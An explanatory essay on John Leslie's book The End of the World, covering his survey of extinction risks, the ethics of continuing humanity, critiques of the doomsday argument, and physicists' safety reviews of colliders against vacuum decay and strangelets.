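# John Leslie's The End of the World (1996) and later reasoning about extinction from colliders and AI

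## What does Leslie's book say could end the human race, and why would that matter?

John Leslie (born 1940) is a Canadian philosopher who taught at the University of Guelph in Ontario. His book *The End of the World: The Science and Ethics of Human Extinction* (1996) surveys the ways the human race might die out and makes two arguments. The first is that we have a duty to keep the human race going, which Leslie thinks many of his colleagues wrongly deny. The second is the doomsday argument, which he developed from an idea of the cosmologist Brandon Carter. Leslie argues that our early place among all humans should raise our probability for what he calls Doom Soon, the hypothesis that humans die out within the next few centuries, before spreading through the galaxy. The rival hypothesis, Doom Delayed, is that humans survive much longer, so that nearly all humans are born after us.

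Both arguments grew out of Leslie's earlier work on cosmology and religion. According to the Lifeboat Foundation's short biography, *John Leslie, M.Litt. (Oxford), F.R.S.C*, he argued in *Value and Existence* (1979) for an idea, going back to Plato, that the universe may exist because it is good that it should. That led him to fine-tuning, the apparent fact that intelligent life could evolve only because the universe's basic parameters fall within narrow limits. A creator might explain this, or there might be many varied universes, with observers only in the hospitable ones. The second explanation relies on an observation selection effect, a bias in evidence that arises because only those who survive or exist can observe it. The doomsday argument applies similar reasoning to our position in time.

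The book has seven chapters. The first two describe the dangers, and the third discusses how to judge them. The fourth, "Why Prolong Human History?", covers the ethics. The next two cover the doomsday argument, and the last covers nuclear revenge and the prisoner's dilemma, a puzzle in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, so both betray and end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

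### Earlier writing on human extinction

Most serious writing on human extinction before Leslie was about nuclear weapons. Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein warned of "universal death" in their 1955 manifesto, and Russell told Einstein in a letter that biological warfare would eventually pose the same threat, according to a review of Toby Ord's *The Precipice* in The New York Review of Books. The journalist Jonathan Schell made the loss of future generations central to *The Fate of the Earth* (1982), where he called extinction a "second death" on top of the deaths of the living. In December 1983 Richard Turco and colleagues published their nuclear winter calculations in *Science*. They found that smoke and dust from a nuclear war would block sunlight and chill the continents, which could kill people far from any target. Smith (1998) still cites that paper in *John Leslie, The End Of The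 World*, a critical notice of Leslie's book.

The philosopher Derek Parfit ended *Reasons and Persons* (1984) by comparing three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, and a war that kills everyone. He supposed that most people see a greater difference between the first two than between the last two. Parfit thought the difference between the last two was far greater, because survivors could rebuild and civilization might go on for a very long time. Leslie had already written about extinction in his article *Why Not Let Life Become Extinct?* (1983).

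Hardly any of the individual dangers in Leslie's book were new in 1996. Reilly (1998), a lawyer with an interest in philosophy, calls most of them derivative in the review *The Long View* and complains that Leslie piles them up without much attention to order or plausibility. The idea of a survey wasn't new either, since Isaac Asimov had written one for general readers, *A Choice of Catastrophes*, in 1979. Routledge advertised Leslie's book as "the first comprehensive survey", a publisher's claim that is easier to defend with the word "academic" added. Leslie's contribution was to put comets, nanotechnology, falling birth rates and moral theories on one list and ask whether each could leave nobody alive. John Allemang, in the Quill and Quire review *The End of the World*, found it unusual for a philosopher to treat supernovas and nanotechnology with the same intellectual respect as determinism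 and ethical values. A single list also makes it possible to ask about the total risk, which a book about nuclear war cannot do.

### The inventory

Ronald Bracewell, an electrical engineer at Stanford, described the dangers in Leslie's book group by group in his Times Higher Education review, *Apocalypse sooner or later* (1996).

| Group | Dangers |
|---|---|
| Already well recognized | Nuclear war; biological war; chemical war; loss of the ozone layer; greenhouse warming; pollution; disease |
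| Often unrecognized, natural | Volcanoes; asteroids and comets; an ice age brought on by an interstellar cloud; a nearby supernova; other huge explosions in space; the unpredictable breakdown of a complex system; something unknown |
| Often unrecognized, man-made | Unwillingness to raise children; genetic engineering; nanotechnology; computers; some other technology on which survival had come to depend, perhaps in farming; a new big bang in a laboratory; a phase transition that destroys everything; extraterrestrials; something unknown |
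| From philosophy | Threats associated with religions; Schopenhauer's pessimism; negative utilitarianism; the prisoner's dilemma |

The phase transition is vacuum decay, a change of empty space to a lower-energy state that would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy all matter it reached. In *The end is nigh* (1996), an essay published shortly before the book, Leslie pairs it with the strangelet, a hypothetical lump of quark matter that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself. Extraterrestrials are an odd entry among the man-made dangers, presumably included because we might provoke them.

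The entries differ a lot in quality. One is unwillingness to raise children. By Reilly's account, Leslie says the human race would be extinct by 2400 if it had Germany's birth rate. That looks too fast. At about 1.3 children per woman, each generation is a little over three fifths the size of the one before. Fourteen such generations would reduce the 5.7 billion people of 1996 to something like seven million. That would be a collapse, but it would leave many people who could still decide to have more children.

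Leslie treats global warming more carefully, using his usual method of starting from the official forecast, asking what it omits, and looking for a feedback loop. He says the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change rejected worst-case estimates because it needed a consensus that would sway politicians. In the worst case, warming land and continental shelves release methane, which warms them further, so they release more. By his figure, methane warms some 30 times as strongly as carbon dioxide, molecule for molecule. *'Doom soon' scenarios* (Leslie, 2002) added two more loops. Heat kills vegetation, and the bare land gets hotter still. Water vapor, which at present tends to form clouds that reflect more heat than they trap, might also become a disastrous greenhouse gas. For the endpoint, he cites James Lovelock, the author of *Gaia*, who wrote that Earth could heat almost to the temperature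 of boiling water.

He needs an endpoint that extreme. Bracewell raises the obvious objection that people in the emptier parts of the world would surely survive pollution. Leslie answers that some effects of pollution are global. But a loop that amplifies warming does not necessarily cause runaway warming. Suppose each degree of warming causes a further *f* degrees. The total is then 1 + *f* + *f*² and so on, which adds up to 1/(1 − *f*) times the original warming as long as *f* is below 1. If *f* is one half, warming doubles and then stops. The temperature keeps climbing only if *f* reaches 1, and Leslie's two essays describe the loops without showing that it does. His complaint about neglected worst cases has held up better. Luke Kemp and colleagues made a similar one in 2022, when they asked the panel for a report on catastrophic climate change.

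By 2002 Leslie considered biological warfare the most likely cause of premature human extinction. He looks for things that have already happened to animals and asks what prevents a human version. When myxomatosis first reached Australia, it killed all but two in every thousand infected rabbits. The visna virus, a relative of HIV, spreads among sheep by coughing. Australian researchers made a modified mousepox by mistake, and it killed every infected mouse. Gene splicing, production small enough to fit in a bottle, and aerosol delivery make germs a weapon for poor countries. An aggressor would presumably vaccinate its own people first, but the vaccine might fail, or a government losing a war might take the risk anyway.

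The weak point is again the step from catastrophe to extinction. In 1996, a disaster that spared two people in a thousand would have left more than eleven million alive. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), a paper on the costs and benefits of research, uses answers from a forecasting tournament that counted a fall below 5,000 people as extinction. The answers imply that if a genetically engineered pandemic occurs, the chance of extinction is 0.2 percent according to superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate prediction) and 3.9 percent according to specialists. The implied yearly risks of extinction from such a pandemic are 0.00016 percent and about 0.023 percent. If those rates held for five centuries, the total risk would be under 0.1 percent by the superforecasters' figures and about 11 percent by the specialists'. Leslie's first guess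 for all dangers together over five centuries, before he applied the doomsday argument, was 5 percent.

So his emphasis on disease still looks reasonable, at least to people who work on it. Computers have moved up the most in rankings of the risks. They are one of nine entries in the man-made group of Bracewell's list, but Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), probably the best-known recent survey of extinction risks, ranks artificial intelligence and biotechnology as the greatest dangers. Torres (2025) cites Ord's estimate of about 1 in 10 for an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within a century.

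### Why philosophy is on the list

Leslie thinks moral theories could endanger humanity indirectly. Survival may at some point depend on a sacrifice, such as cutting greenhouse gases or holding fire after a first nuclear strike, and people who see nothing bad in extinction have less reason to make it. He also has in mind the AI researchers who would welcome our replacement by computers. He partly retreats in *The end is nigh*, where he calls such doctrines a threat "assuming that anyone listened to philosophers", and he does not name a government that has acted on them. Still, he kept them on his list of threats. The abstract of *Risking human extinction* (Leslie, 1999) lists the arguments of philosophers who see no duty to continue the species alongside nuclear war and new diseases, and Leslie again urges resistance to such arguments in *The risk that humans will soon be extinct* (2010).

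*How Could an Empty World Be Better than a Populated One?* (Knutsson, 2016) quotes a line from the book in which Leslie speaks of "scores" of professional philosophers who see no moral reason to prolong human history. They hold this view for different reasons.

Some philosophers argue that if we destroyed the ozone layer and died out, we would violate no right of the people who would otherwise have lived in the year 2500, because someone who never exists cannot have had a right to be born. Leslie's 1983 article cites Trudy Govier and Jan Narveson for this indifference to whether possible happy people ever exist. Narveson holds that we should favor making people happy but be neutral about making happy people.

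Others think of ethics as a way of reducing conflict between whatever people exist. Leslie's main target here is John Rawls, who derived principles of justice from what self-interested people would agree to if they did not know their own place in society. Reilly reports Leslie's objection that fairness requires us to treat people equally but gives no reason to prefer a large population to a small one, or even to none. In *Why Not Let Life Become Extinct?*, Leslie had made the related point that contract theorists have no grounds for doubling the population even if the spread of happiness stayed exactly the same. He considered that a fatal defect.

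Negative utilitarians aim only to reduce suffering, an idea that goes back to Karl Popper's *The Open Society and Its Enemies*. Since an empty world contains no suffering, their view implies that no populated world, however happy, can be better.

### The case for a duty, and the replies

Leslie wrote a chapter on why human history should continue. His 1983 article opens by asking whether Earth would be "sadly underpopulated" if all life on it had died. He answers yes, against those who say that nothing can be sad when nobody is left to be sad about it and those who prefer an empty world because living can be nasty. It therefore seems unfair that Finneron-Burns, in *'Humanity'*, puts him among the philosophers who take the badness of extinction for granted and go straight to ways of avoiding it.

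The positive case rests on value instead of rights. Happy lives are good, and a world that contains them is better than one that doesn't, so we have a reason to see that such lives continue, whether or not anyone has a right to be born. This fits with *Value and Existence*, since a philosopher who thinks that goodness might explain why there is a universe at all won't be troubled by an obligation owed to nobody. Readers who find that metaphysics hard to accept can consider misery instead. Nearly everyone agrees that it would be wrong to create a child whose whole life would be agony, even though the child we don't create isn't there to benefit. If we can have a reason to prevent suffering in this way, it is hard to see why we couldn't also have a reason to create happy lives.

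Philosophers call the refusal to draw that parallel the procreation asymmetry, and they still dispute it. Mogensen's *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* has a section on it, next to one on negative utilitarianism. The Swedish philosopher Lars Bergström stated the asymmetry in 1978, in a passage that Knutsson translates. He wrote that it makes no great difference whether there are ten or a hundred more happy generations, but that the difference is substantial if the generations are unhappy.

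Leslie's view also faces a problem that Parfit named the repugnant conclusion. If extra happy lives always make the world better, then a vast population whose lives are barely worth living can be better than a smaller one whose lives are excellent. In *Doom soon?*, a review otherwise sympathetic to the book's main thrust, Tännsjö (1997) criticizes Leslie for neglecting this problem.

The reply that is hardest for Leslie to answer is a repaired version of Narveson's neutrality. The repair is needed because of an argument by John Broome. It involves three worlds: one without Ann, one where she is fairly happy, and one where she is very happy. If adding Ann is neutral, meaning that it makes the world neither better nor worse, then both worlds with Ann are exactly as good as the world without her, and so as good as each other. But the world where she is very happy is better, since it is better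 for her and worse for nobody. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, therefore restricts the claim, so that adding a happy person is neutral only if no other outcome would have been better for that person.

Someone who holds this view can condemn nearly everything on Bracewell's list, because wars, plagues and asteroids kill people who already exist. The disagreement with Leslie is narrower than his rhetoric suggests. One difference concerns the list's entry on unwillingness to raise children. If everyone freely chose to have none, and nobody suffered as a result (which is doubtful for the last generation), Leslie would object and a neutralist would not. They would also differ on how much to give up to remove a small risk of extinction, since anyone who counts only the people now alive will give up less than someone who also counts all the people who might follow.

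Knutsson aims his main objection at Parfit, but it also applies to Leslie, and it holds even if happy lives add value. He argues that as long as humans exist, they may bring about a future much worse than an empty world, for example through a tyrannical world government or an unstoppable artificial intelligence. Whether to prolong human history then depends on the expected value of the future. Knutsson believes that value is negative, although he rejects violence and offers no calculation. Leslie's duty depends on the same value, so he has to assume it is positive. An estimate of how likely we are to survive does not show that it is.

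## How does the doomsday argument work, and does it succeed?

Brandon Carter thought of the doomsday argument in the early 1980s but, as Leslie puts it, kept fairly quiet about it. Lubbock writes in *The Odds on Doomsday* that Leslie heard of the idea through academic rumor, reconstructed it, and published it in 1989. The Princeton astrophysicist Richard Gott found a separate version. He treated the present as a random moment in our species' history, which has lasted roughly 200,000 years so far, and inferred with 95 percent confidence that we have between 5,100 years and 7.8 million years left.

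Leslie measures our place in human history by births instead of years. Because of the population explosion, roughly one in ten of all humans born so far is alive today. If we die out soon, we will have lived at a fairly ordinary point in human history. Leslie estimates in *The end is nigh* that if our descendants fill the galaxy, perhaps fewer than one in ten million humans will have lived when we did. He thinks we should be reluctant to believe we are that exceptional when it is fairly easy to believe in extinction instead.

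### From numbered balls to numbered people

The argument relies on Bayes's rule, which gives the effect of new evidence on the probability of a hypothesis. For two rival hypotheses it is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second. The philosopher Mark Greenberg illustrates this in a 1999 review of the book in the London Review of Books. An urn contains either 10 or 100 balls, numbered from 1, and you draw ball 3. The chance of drawing it was 1 in 10 if there are 10 balls and 1 in 100 if there are 100, so the likelihood ratio is 10. If you began with even odds, you should now be about 91 percent sure that there are 10 balls.

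The calculation works because each ball is more likely to be drawn when there are fewer of them, not because 3 is a low number. Drawing ball 20 from an urn of either 20 or 40 balls doubles the odds that it holds 20, even though 20 is in the middle of 40. Leslie often writes that a long human future would make us "exceptionally early", but as Greenberg points out, the calculation doesn't depend on this.

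The same reasoning applies with people in place of balls. Your birth rank, your place among all human births, is roughly 50 billion. Schwarz's *Reasoning about doom* uses totals from a version by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which 100 billion humans will ever live under Doom Soon and 100 trillion under Doom Delayed. If you were equally likely to have any rank, the chance of having yours was 1 in 100 billion under Doom Soon and 1 in 100 trillion under Doom Delayed, a likelihood ratio of 1,000. Leslie's initial 5 percent for Doom Soon amounts to odds of 1 to 19. Multiplying those odds by 1,000 gives 1,000 to 19, or a probability of about 98 percent.

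The result depends heavily on how many people would ever live under Doom Delayed. If that total were only a trillion, the ratio would be 10 and the probability of Doom Soon would rise to just 34 percent. The argument also only adjusts an existing estimate of the risk, without identifying a new danger or giving a date for extinction.

### Leslie's own figures

Leslie's estimates are far below 98 percent. In his February 1996 essay, he raises the probability of extinction within five centuries from 5 percent to 40 percent. In the book, published the following month, he puts the chance of survival at perhaps 70 percent, which leaves 30 percent for extinction. He told Smith privately that his estimate before applying the doomsday argument was again 5 percent. Moving from 5 to 30 percent requires a likelihood ratio of only about 8, and moving to 40 percent requires about 13.

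Leslie discounts the argument because the future may not yet be determined. The argument treats you as a random member of a complete list of humans, but there is no complete list if its length depends on events that nothing has settled yet. Olum (2000), in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, describes an experimenter who puts people in rooms 1 to 10 and fills another 990 rooms only if a later coin toss comes out a certain way. If nothing determines the toss in advance, she can't give you an equal chance of being in each room that will eventually be occupied, because she has to fill the first ten before she knows how many there will be. Olum suspects that Leslie discounts the argument for this reason.

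The size of the discount is a guess. One way to reconstruct it is to take a weighted average of 98 percent, for a fixed future, and 5 percent, for an open one. That gives 30 percent if the fixed future has a weight of a little over a quarter, but nothing in physics determines that weight. Olum also finds it strange that the risk of a disaster should depend on how we interpret quantum mechanics, since some interpretations are deterministic and others are not. Leslie's confidence seems to have dropped. In 1999 he wrote of a "weakened form" of the argument that allows for indeterminism. In *Infinitely long afterlives and the doomsday argument* (2008), he accepted that such reasoning might not support a strongly pessimistic conclusion in an indeterministic world.

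The starting figure has problems too. Bracewell complains that after two chapters of detailed risks, Leslie declines to combine them mathematically and reports only what he "feels inclined to say". Leslie's excuse is that the total risk can't exceed 100 percent, but it never would with the standard method, which multiplies the chances of surviving each danger. Twenty independent dangers at 10 percent each give a total risk of 88 percent, not 200. Ten at half a percent each give just under 5 percent, so Leslie's guess is at least reasonable if most of the dangers on his list are very unlikely to kill everybody. Bracewell is right that Leslie should have shown his working, because the doomsday argument multiplies any error in the initial odds.

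### Treating yourself as a random human

Leslie argues in *The End of the World* that we can reason as if we were random members of a group, even though no lottery assigned our birth dates. He defends this with a thought experiment in which an experimenter gives one emerald each to three people in one century and to 5,000 others several centuries later. You have an emerald but don't know which century you live in. If everyone with an emerald bets on the later century, 5,000 people win and three lose, so that is the sensible bet. It remains sensible even if you could never have lived in the other century.

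This is convincing for the emerald story, but in that story both batches of people exist. We are more like someone who knows that she has one of the three early emeralds and doesn't know whether the experimenter will ever hand out the other 5,000. If a fair coin decides, Leslie's reasoning implies that she should be almost certain the second batch will never come. Yet if many experimenters did this, about half of the early recipients would be followed by a second batch, and anyone who had bet heavily against it would lose money. Leslie saw the difficulty, and Olum quotes him as saying that in such cases we must stop judging probabilities by the bets that would pay off over endless repetitions. That is awkward because Leslie used winning bets to support the emerald case.

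Greenberg sets two conditions for inferring from a draw of ball 3 that the urn is small, and one is that the ball was drawn at random. If balls 11 to 100 are heavy and always sink out of reach, drawing ball 3 gives no evidence about whether they are there. He says people considering the doomsday argument are in a similar position, since they pick themselves as the sample and can't pick anyone born later.

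His other condition is that the small urn must be certain to contain the ball. Suppose the small set could be any ten of the hundred balls. Ball 3 then has a 1 in 10 chance of being included and, if it is, a 1 in 10 chance of being drawn. That makes 1 in 100, the same as with the full hundred, so drawing it is no evidence for either urn. Greenberg uses this to pose a dilemma. If you could have had any birth rank among the trillions of Doom Delayed, you were not guaranteed to exist under Doom Soon. If instead the first 100 billion people would be the same in either case, you were always going to have an early rank, and having one is no evidence for Doom Soon.

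According to Greenberg, Leslie replied that the only relevant probability is that of finding yourself in the twentieth century, given that you were born human. He also found it counterintuitive that anyone's chance of being born should rise with the number of humans. In a public exchange he insisted that only the actual course of history counts, and that a vast future would make us exceptionally early even if we could not have been born later. But if an urn might hold either all of a hundred numbered balls or only ten of them, learning that ball 3 is in it favors the full hundred. Leslie takes your existence as given, so he needs a reason why learning that you exist doesn't similarly favor a larger human population.

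Sober, in *An Empirical Critique of Two Versions of the Doomsday Argument*, objects to the urn model. Leslie had defended such models with everyday cases, such as comparing a driver who has had twenty accidents with one who drives just as much and has had none. Sober accepts the model there because drivers do have a tendency to crash, but he sees no process that assigns people their dates of birth. He also offers an empirical test, arguing that if Leslie were right, organizations that Sober joined early in life should tend to fold sooner than those he joined later, and they don't.

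Sober's test doesn't work. It requires that all the organizations be equally old and still exist. If his joining date is a random moment in an organization's life, the likelihood of any particular past date is one divided by the organization's total lifespan, whether he joined at ten or at fifty. Leslie's assumption therefore predicts no such pattern. Sober's demand for a physical process also looks too strict. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) note in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* that we can assign equal probabilities to three closed doors without supposing that anyone hid the prize at random, because equal probabilities can just express ignorance.

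### Is your existence evidence?

The philosopher Dennis Dieks objected in 1992 that if Doom Delayed contains a thousand times as many people, it may have had a thousand times the chance of containing you. The objection relies on the rule that your existence favors hypotheses on which more observers exist, which Bostrom later named the self-indication assumption.

Kopf, Krtouš and Page (1994), in *Too Soon for Doom Gloom?*, worked out the effect. Let P₀(N) be the probability that human history contains N people, before you use the fact that you are one of them. Under the self-indication assumption, the probability of finding yourself in a history of N people is proportional to N × P₀(N). Once you are in it, the probability of having any particular birth rank is 1/N. Multiply the two and N cancels, leaving P₀(N). Your birth rank rules out histories too short to include you and changes nothing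 else. With the numbers used above:

| Step | Odds of Doom Soon to Doom Delayed | Probability of Doom Soon |
|---|---|---|
| Before using your existence | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| After weighting by number of people | 1 to 19,000 | about 0.005% |
| After learning your birth rank | 1 to 19 | 5% |

Kopf and colleagues compare this to picking a house at random from two roads, one short and one long. The house is probably on the long road. But if you then learn that it is the third from the north end of its road, the two roads become equally likely, since each has exactly one such house.

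They think P₀ is the more natural place to start, but they don't claim to have refuted the doomsday argument. If your 5 percent already took account of your own existence, the full shift would still apply. Leslie's 5 percent looks like P₀, because he based it on bombs, germs and the ozone layer, not on anybody's chances of being born.

Leslie had considered and rejected this objection. In a passage that Kopf and colleagues quote, he says it treats us as if we had once been "immaterial souls harbouring hopes of becoming embodied", with better hopes the more bodies there were to be. But the self-indication assumption doesn't require such souls. In Olum's example, God tosses a fair coin and creates ten billion people if it lands tails and some smaller number if it lands heads. By Leslie's method, someone who knows only that she exists should give heads a probability of one half whether the smaller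 number is a billion, a thousand or one. If that number is zero, the probability suddenly drops to zero. Under the self-indication assumption, the probability falls smoothly toward zero as the smaller number shrinks.

Garisto (2020), in *How to Select Observers*, traces the disagreement to the order of selection. Suppose one cellblock has two cells and another has six. If you are one of the eight prisoners and your cell is number 2, you are equally likely to be in either block. But if a warden picks a block at random, then picks a cell within it at random, and the cell is number 2, the probability that it is in the small block is three quarters. The doomsday shift requires that one human history becomes real first and that you then get a random place in it. Garisto thinks the assumptions needed for this are somewhat unreasonable, though he also calls the self-indication assumption a "kludge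 factor" when people apply it regardless of how the selection happens.

The assumption has a well-known implication that most people find absurd. Bostrom imagines physicists with two equally plausible theories of the universe, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers. When they plan an experiment to decide between the theories, a "presumptuous philosopher" tells them not to bother, since the fact that we exist already makes the larger universe a trillion times more likely. Olum is prepared to accept this conclusion, but he also suggests that a theory might deserve a lower prior probability in proportion to the size of the universe it implies, which would cancel the larger universe's trillionfold advantage. If we treated long human histories in the same way, the doomsday shift would return, so to avoid it Olum would need a reason to penalize large universes but not long futures.

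Bostrom also gives an example in which Leslie's reasoning leads to an absurd conclusion. Suppose a nearby star has a 90 percent chance of exploding, which humanity would survive, and we firmly resolve to colonize space if it explodes and not otherwise. If colonization would multiply the total number of humans by a thousand, the doomsday argument cuts the probability of an explosion from 90 percent to under 1 percent. This applies even if the star has already exploded and the light hasn't reached us yet. This seems worse than the presumptuous philosopher's conclusion, because it implies that we could prevent supernovas by making plans.

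### Who is on the list

Even someone who sides with Leslie has to choose a reference class, the group of which you regard yourself as a random member. Olum imagines that God creates ten humans if a coin lands heads, and the same ten humans plus 990 chimpanzees if it lands tails. You are one of the humans. If chimpanzees belong to the class, you should be 99 percent sure of heads. If they don't, the probability of heads is one half. It is odd that the answer depends on the mental abilities of chimpanzees when you already know you aren't one. The same problem arises in deciding whether to include our remote descendants and conscious machines.

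Simpson (2016), in *Apocalypse Now?*, considers the worry about which reference class to use harmless. Someone who knew only how many people were born south of her could estimate how many were born north of her, and could do so separately for her town, her country and the world. Each class gives an estimate of its own size. Brewer and colleagues argue similarly, using the species *Homo sapiens* and the wider genus *Homo*, and conclude that the choice of class makes no substantive difference as long as the class is large enough for the question.

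That works for estimating the size of the class itself, but human extinction is a different question. If the class includes 100,000 trillion extraterrestrials who exist whatever happens to us, the total is almost the same under Doom Soon and Doom Delayed, and the likelihood ratio falls from 1,000 to about 1.001. So a follower of Leslie could cancel the argument by believing that enough aliens exist and counting them in the class.

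Simpson also tries to make the argument immune to the self-indication assumption, and estimates the risk of global catastrophe at 0.2 percent a year for the coming century, or about 18 percent in total. He assumes that the total number of observers in the universe does not depend on how large each civilization grows. If civilizations are smaller, there must then be more of them, and so more individuals with a birth rank like ours. But there is no obvious reason why more civilizations would appear if every one died out early. If the total does depend on civilization size, the self-indication assumption cancels the doomsday argument as usual.

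Later work hasn't settled the matter. Matthew Adelstein, in *Alternatives to the self-indication assumption are doomed* (2024), argues that anyone who rejects the assumption must accept the doomsday argument. Brewer and colleagues accepted a version of it in 2026. They multiply the probability that someone with exactly your memories exists by the probability that you would be that person out of all N humans. Your memories include your approximate birth rank, so only one place in history could be yours, and the first factor doesn't grow with N. The second factor is 1/N, which favors smaller totals and so produces the doomsday shift. They keep this factor because without it, and with the priors they use, a person who knew only that she exists could be 99.9 percent sure that life arises on more than one in a thousand suitable sites, which they find unacceptable. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler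 Conjecture* (2026) raises a related problem, that the self-indication assumption favors a crowded universe while we observe a silent one. It proposes that something suppresses observers, so the assumption may introduce a new reason for pessimism even if it defeats the doomsday argument.

The doomsday argument is therefore a consistent way to reason, but Leslie's opponents don't have to adopt it. Someone who treats their own existence as evidence can keep the original 5 percent without making a mistake in probability. Leslie came close to conceding this in 2010, when he called the application of Carter's principle controversial. He still thought it safe to conclude that our chances of colonizing the galaxy "cannot be high".

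## How does Leslie's worry about accelerators compare with later collider safety reviews?

Leslie worried about future particle accelerators, which might exceed the energies that cosmic rays, fast particles from space, reach when they collide. He does not claim in either of his essays that an existing accelerator could destroy the world. In 2002 he wrote that vacuum decay could not begin "even during the next decade" and that the danger "may even be illusory". The physicists who reviewed particular colliders also relied on the comparison with cosmic rays. The dispute that followed was about how much this comparison proves, and how small a risk of destroying the Earth must be to be acceptable.

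### How empty space could decay

Most physicists think fields fill all of space. One of these fields, the Higgs field, gives many particles their mass. A field tends to settle at a value where its energy is low, and Leslie compares it to a ball resting in a hollow on a hillside. A small nudge leaves the ball in the hollow, but a violent push sends it over the rim and into the valley. If the field in our vacuum is like the ball in the hollow, the vacuum is only metastable, and an extremely violent collision might push the field over the rim in one tiny region.

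If the region were small enough, it would simply collapse again. *Destroying the universe*, an essay on an online forum, compares it to a bubble in a carbonated drink. The bubble's wall costs energy in proportion to its area, while its interior releases energy in proportion to its volume. If σ is the cost per unit of area and ε is the energy released per unit of volume, a bubble of radius r has the energy

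E(r) = 4πr²σ − (4/3)πr³ε

This rises until r reaches 2σ/ε and then falls. A smaller bubble therefore shrinks, while a larger one grows, and the energy it releases drives its wall outward at nearly the speed of light. Chemistry as we know it would be impossible inside. Settling other planets would not protect humanity because, as Leslie points out, the bubble would overtake people who had already left the Earth in spaceships.

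The astrophysicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees asked in 1983, thirteen years before Leslie's book, whether an accelerator could set this off. In *Vacuum Stability*, Hut recalls that they found no need to worry. They considered our past light cone, which contains every place and time from which a bubble could have reached us by now. It has survived about 10⁵ cosmic-ray collisions at energies of 10¹¹ GeV or more. (A GeV is a billion electronvolts, a unit of energy.) The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, was designed for collisions of about 14,000 GeV, roughly seven million times less.

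Leslie put the limit of safety in the same place. He feared experiments beyond it, and mentioned the physicist Steven Weinberg's idea of using lasers to accelerate single particles to the Planck energy. That is about 10¹⁹ GeV, a hundred million times the energy of the collisions that Hut and Rees counted. In 1996 he had reported that some physicists expected dangerous energies to be attainable within two centuries. He also thought the physics so difficult that perhaps only experiments could show there was no risk, and running them would mean taking that risk. Rees had written that caution should be urged, "if not enforced", and Leslie said he fully supported enforcement.

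Energy alone is probably the wrong measure, though. According to *Destroying the universe*, a Higgs bubble large enough to grow would take less than a kilojoule, but the energy would have to be in a great many Higgs particles arranged very precisely in a tiny space. A collision between two particles hardly ever produces such an arrangement, so a machine could go well beyond cosmic-ray energies and still be harmless. But cosmic rays provide very little evidence about the safety of a machine built to make many particles converge on one point.

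### Strangelets, the atmosphere and the Moon

Ordinary nuclei consist of up and down quarks. A strangelet would also contain many of the heavier strange quarks, and some theorists have suggested that such matter might be more stable than ordinary nuclei. The danger would depend on its electric charge. A positive strangelet would gather electrons around it and behave like an unusual atom. A negative one would attract a nucleus, absorb it and become positive, then capture electrons until it was negative again and could absorb another nucleus. This could repeat, with nothing obvious to stop it, until the strangelet had consumed the Earth.

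In February 1996 Leslie conceded that physicists expected quark matter to repel ordinary matter. But he questioned the popular argument that cosmic rays would already have caused the disaster if it were possible. He wrote that cosmic rays would make only minuscule lumps of quark matter high in the atmosphere, where the lumps might decay before touching enough matter to grow.

Physicists took up the problem three years later, for a different reason. Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was about to open the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which collides gold nuclei. Scientific American published a letter from Walter Wagner asking whether the collider could create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek dismissed that idea in his reply but mentioned strangelets, and alarming newspaper stories followed. Brookhaven's director then commissioned a review from Wilczek and three other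 physicists.

In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues deal with vacuum decay briefly. About 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions have occurred in our past light cone, against 2 × 10¹¹ planned at RHIC over ten years, so they put the chance of disaster below 2 × 10⁻³⁶. They spend far longer on strangelets. Like Leslie, they consider an atmosphere a poor test, but their reason is that cosmic rays there mostly hit light nuclei, which are unlikely to produce strange matter. They instead use the Moon, which has no atmosphere and a surface rich in iron. Iron nuclei from space have struck iron there about 10²⁸ times in five billion years. A strangelet made in lunar rock would touch ordinary matter at once, which answers Leslie's objection.

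In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999) identified a different weakness in using the Moon as a test. A strangelet made in a collider might come out almost at rest, because the two beams meet head-on. But when a cosmic ray hits a stationary target such as the Moon, any strangelet it produces may fly off at nearly the speed of light and break up in the next collision. The Moon could then have survived only because no strangelet ever stopped there intact.

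Dar and colleagues considered the head-on collisions that occasionally occur between cosmic rays in interstellar space. Slow strangelets from these collisions would drift into the clouds that form new stars and later destroy the stars in something like a supernova. Astronomers see at most about five supernovae per thousand years in a typical galaxy, and Dar and colleagues assumed that strangelets could not be raising that rate by more than half without anyone noticing. This limits the chance of producing a dangerous strangelet to 10⁻¹⁹ per collision. For RHIC, with 2 × 10¹⁰ collisions a year for ten years, the limit is 2 × 10⁻⁸ in total.

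This argument fails if strangelets decay. One that lasted longer than a ten-millionth of a second could stop in the material around a collider and begin to grow, while a similar one in space would decay millions of years before it could join a star. In 1996 Leslie had already made the same basic point about the atmosphere. Jaffe and colleagues credit the point to correspondence with Wagner and Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge. Leslie does not appear in their references or in those of Dar and colleagues, and nothing indicates that they got the idea from him.

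### How small is small enough?

These figures are risk bounds, meaning upper limits on a probability rather than estimates of it. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2000) multiplied them by a world population of six billion to show how many expected deaths they would allow. The table extends his calculation to each of the main bounds for ten years of RHIC.

| Evidence and assumption | Risk bound | Expected deaths at the bound |
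|---|---|---|
| Moon: iron hitting iron, at lower energies than RHIC's | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.12 |
| Supernova rates | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 120 |
| Moon: very heavy nuclei hitting iron, at lower energies | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 12,000 |
| Moon: iron hitting iron, at RHIC's energies | 10⁻⁵ | 60,000 |
| Moon: very heavy nuclei hitting iron, at RHIC's energies | 1 (no limit) | no limit |

The last row is closest to the actual experiment, and in that case the Moon provides no limit. Jaffe and colleagues preferred the first row because they thought that lower energies were more likely to make strangelets and that iron was heavy enough.

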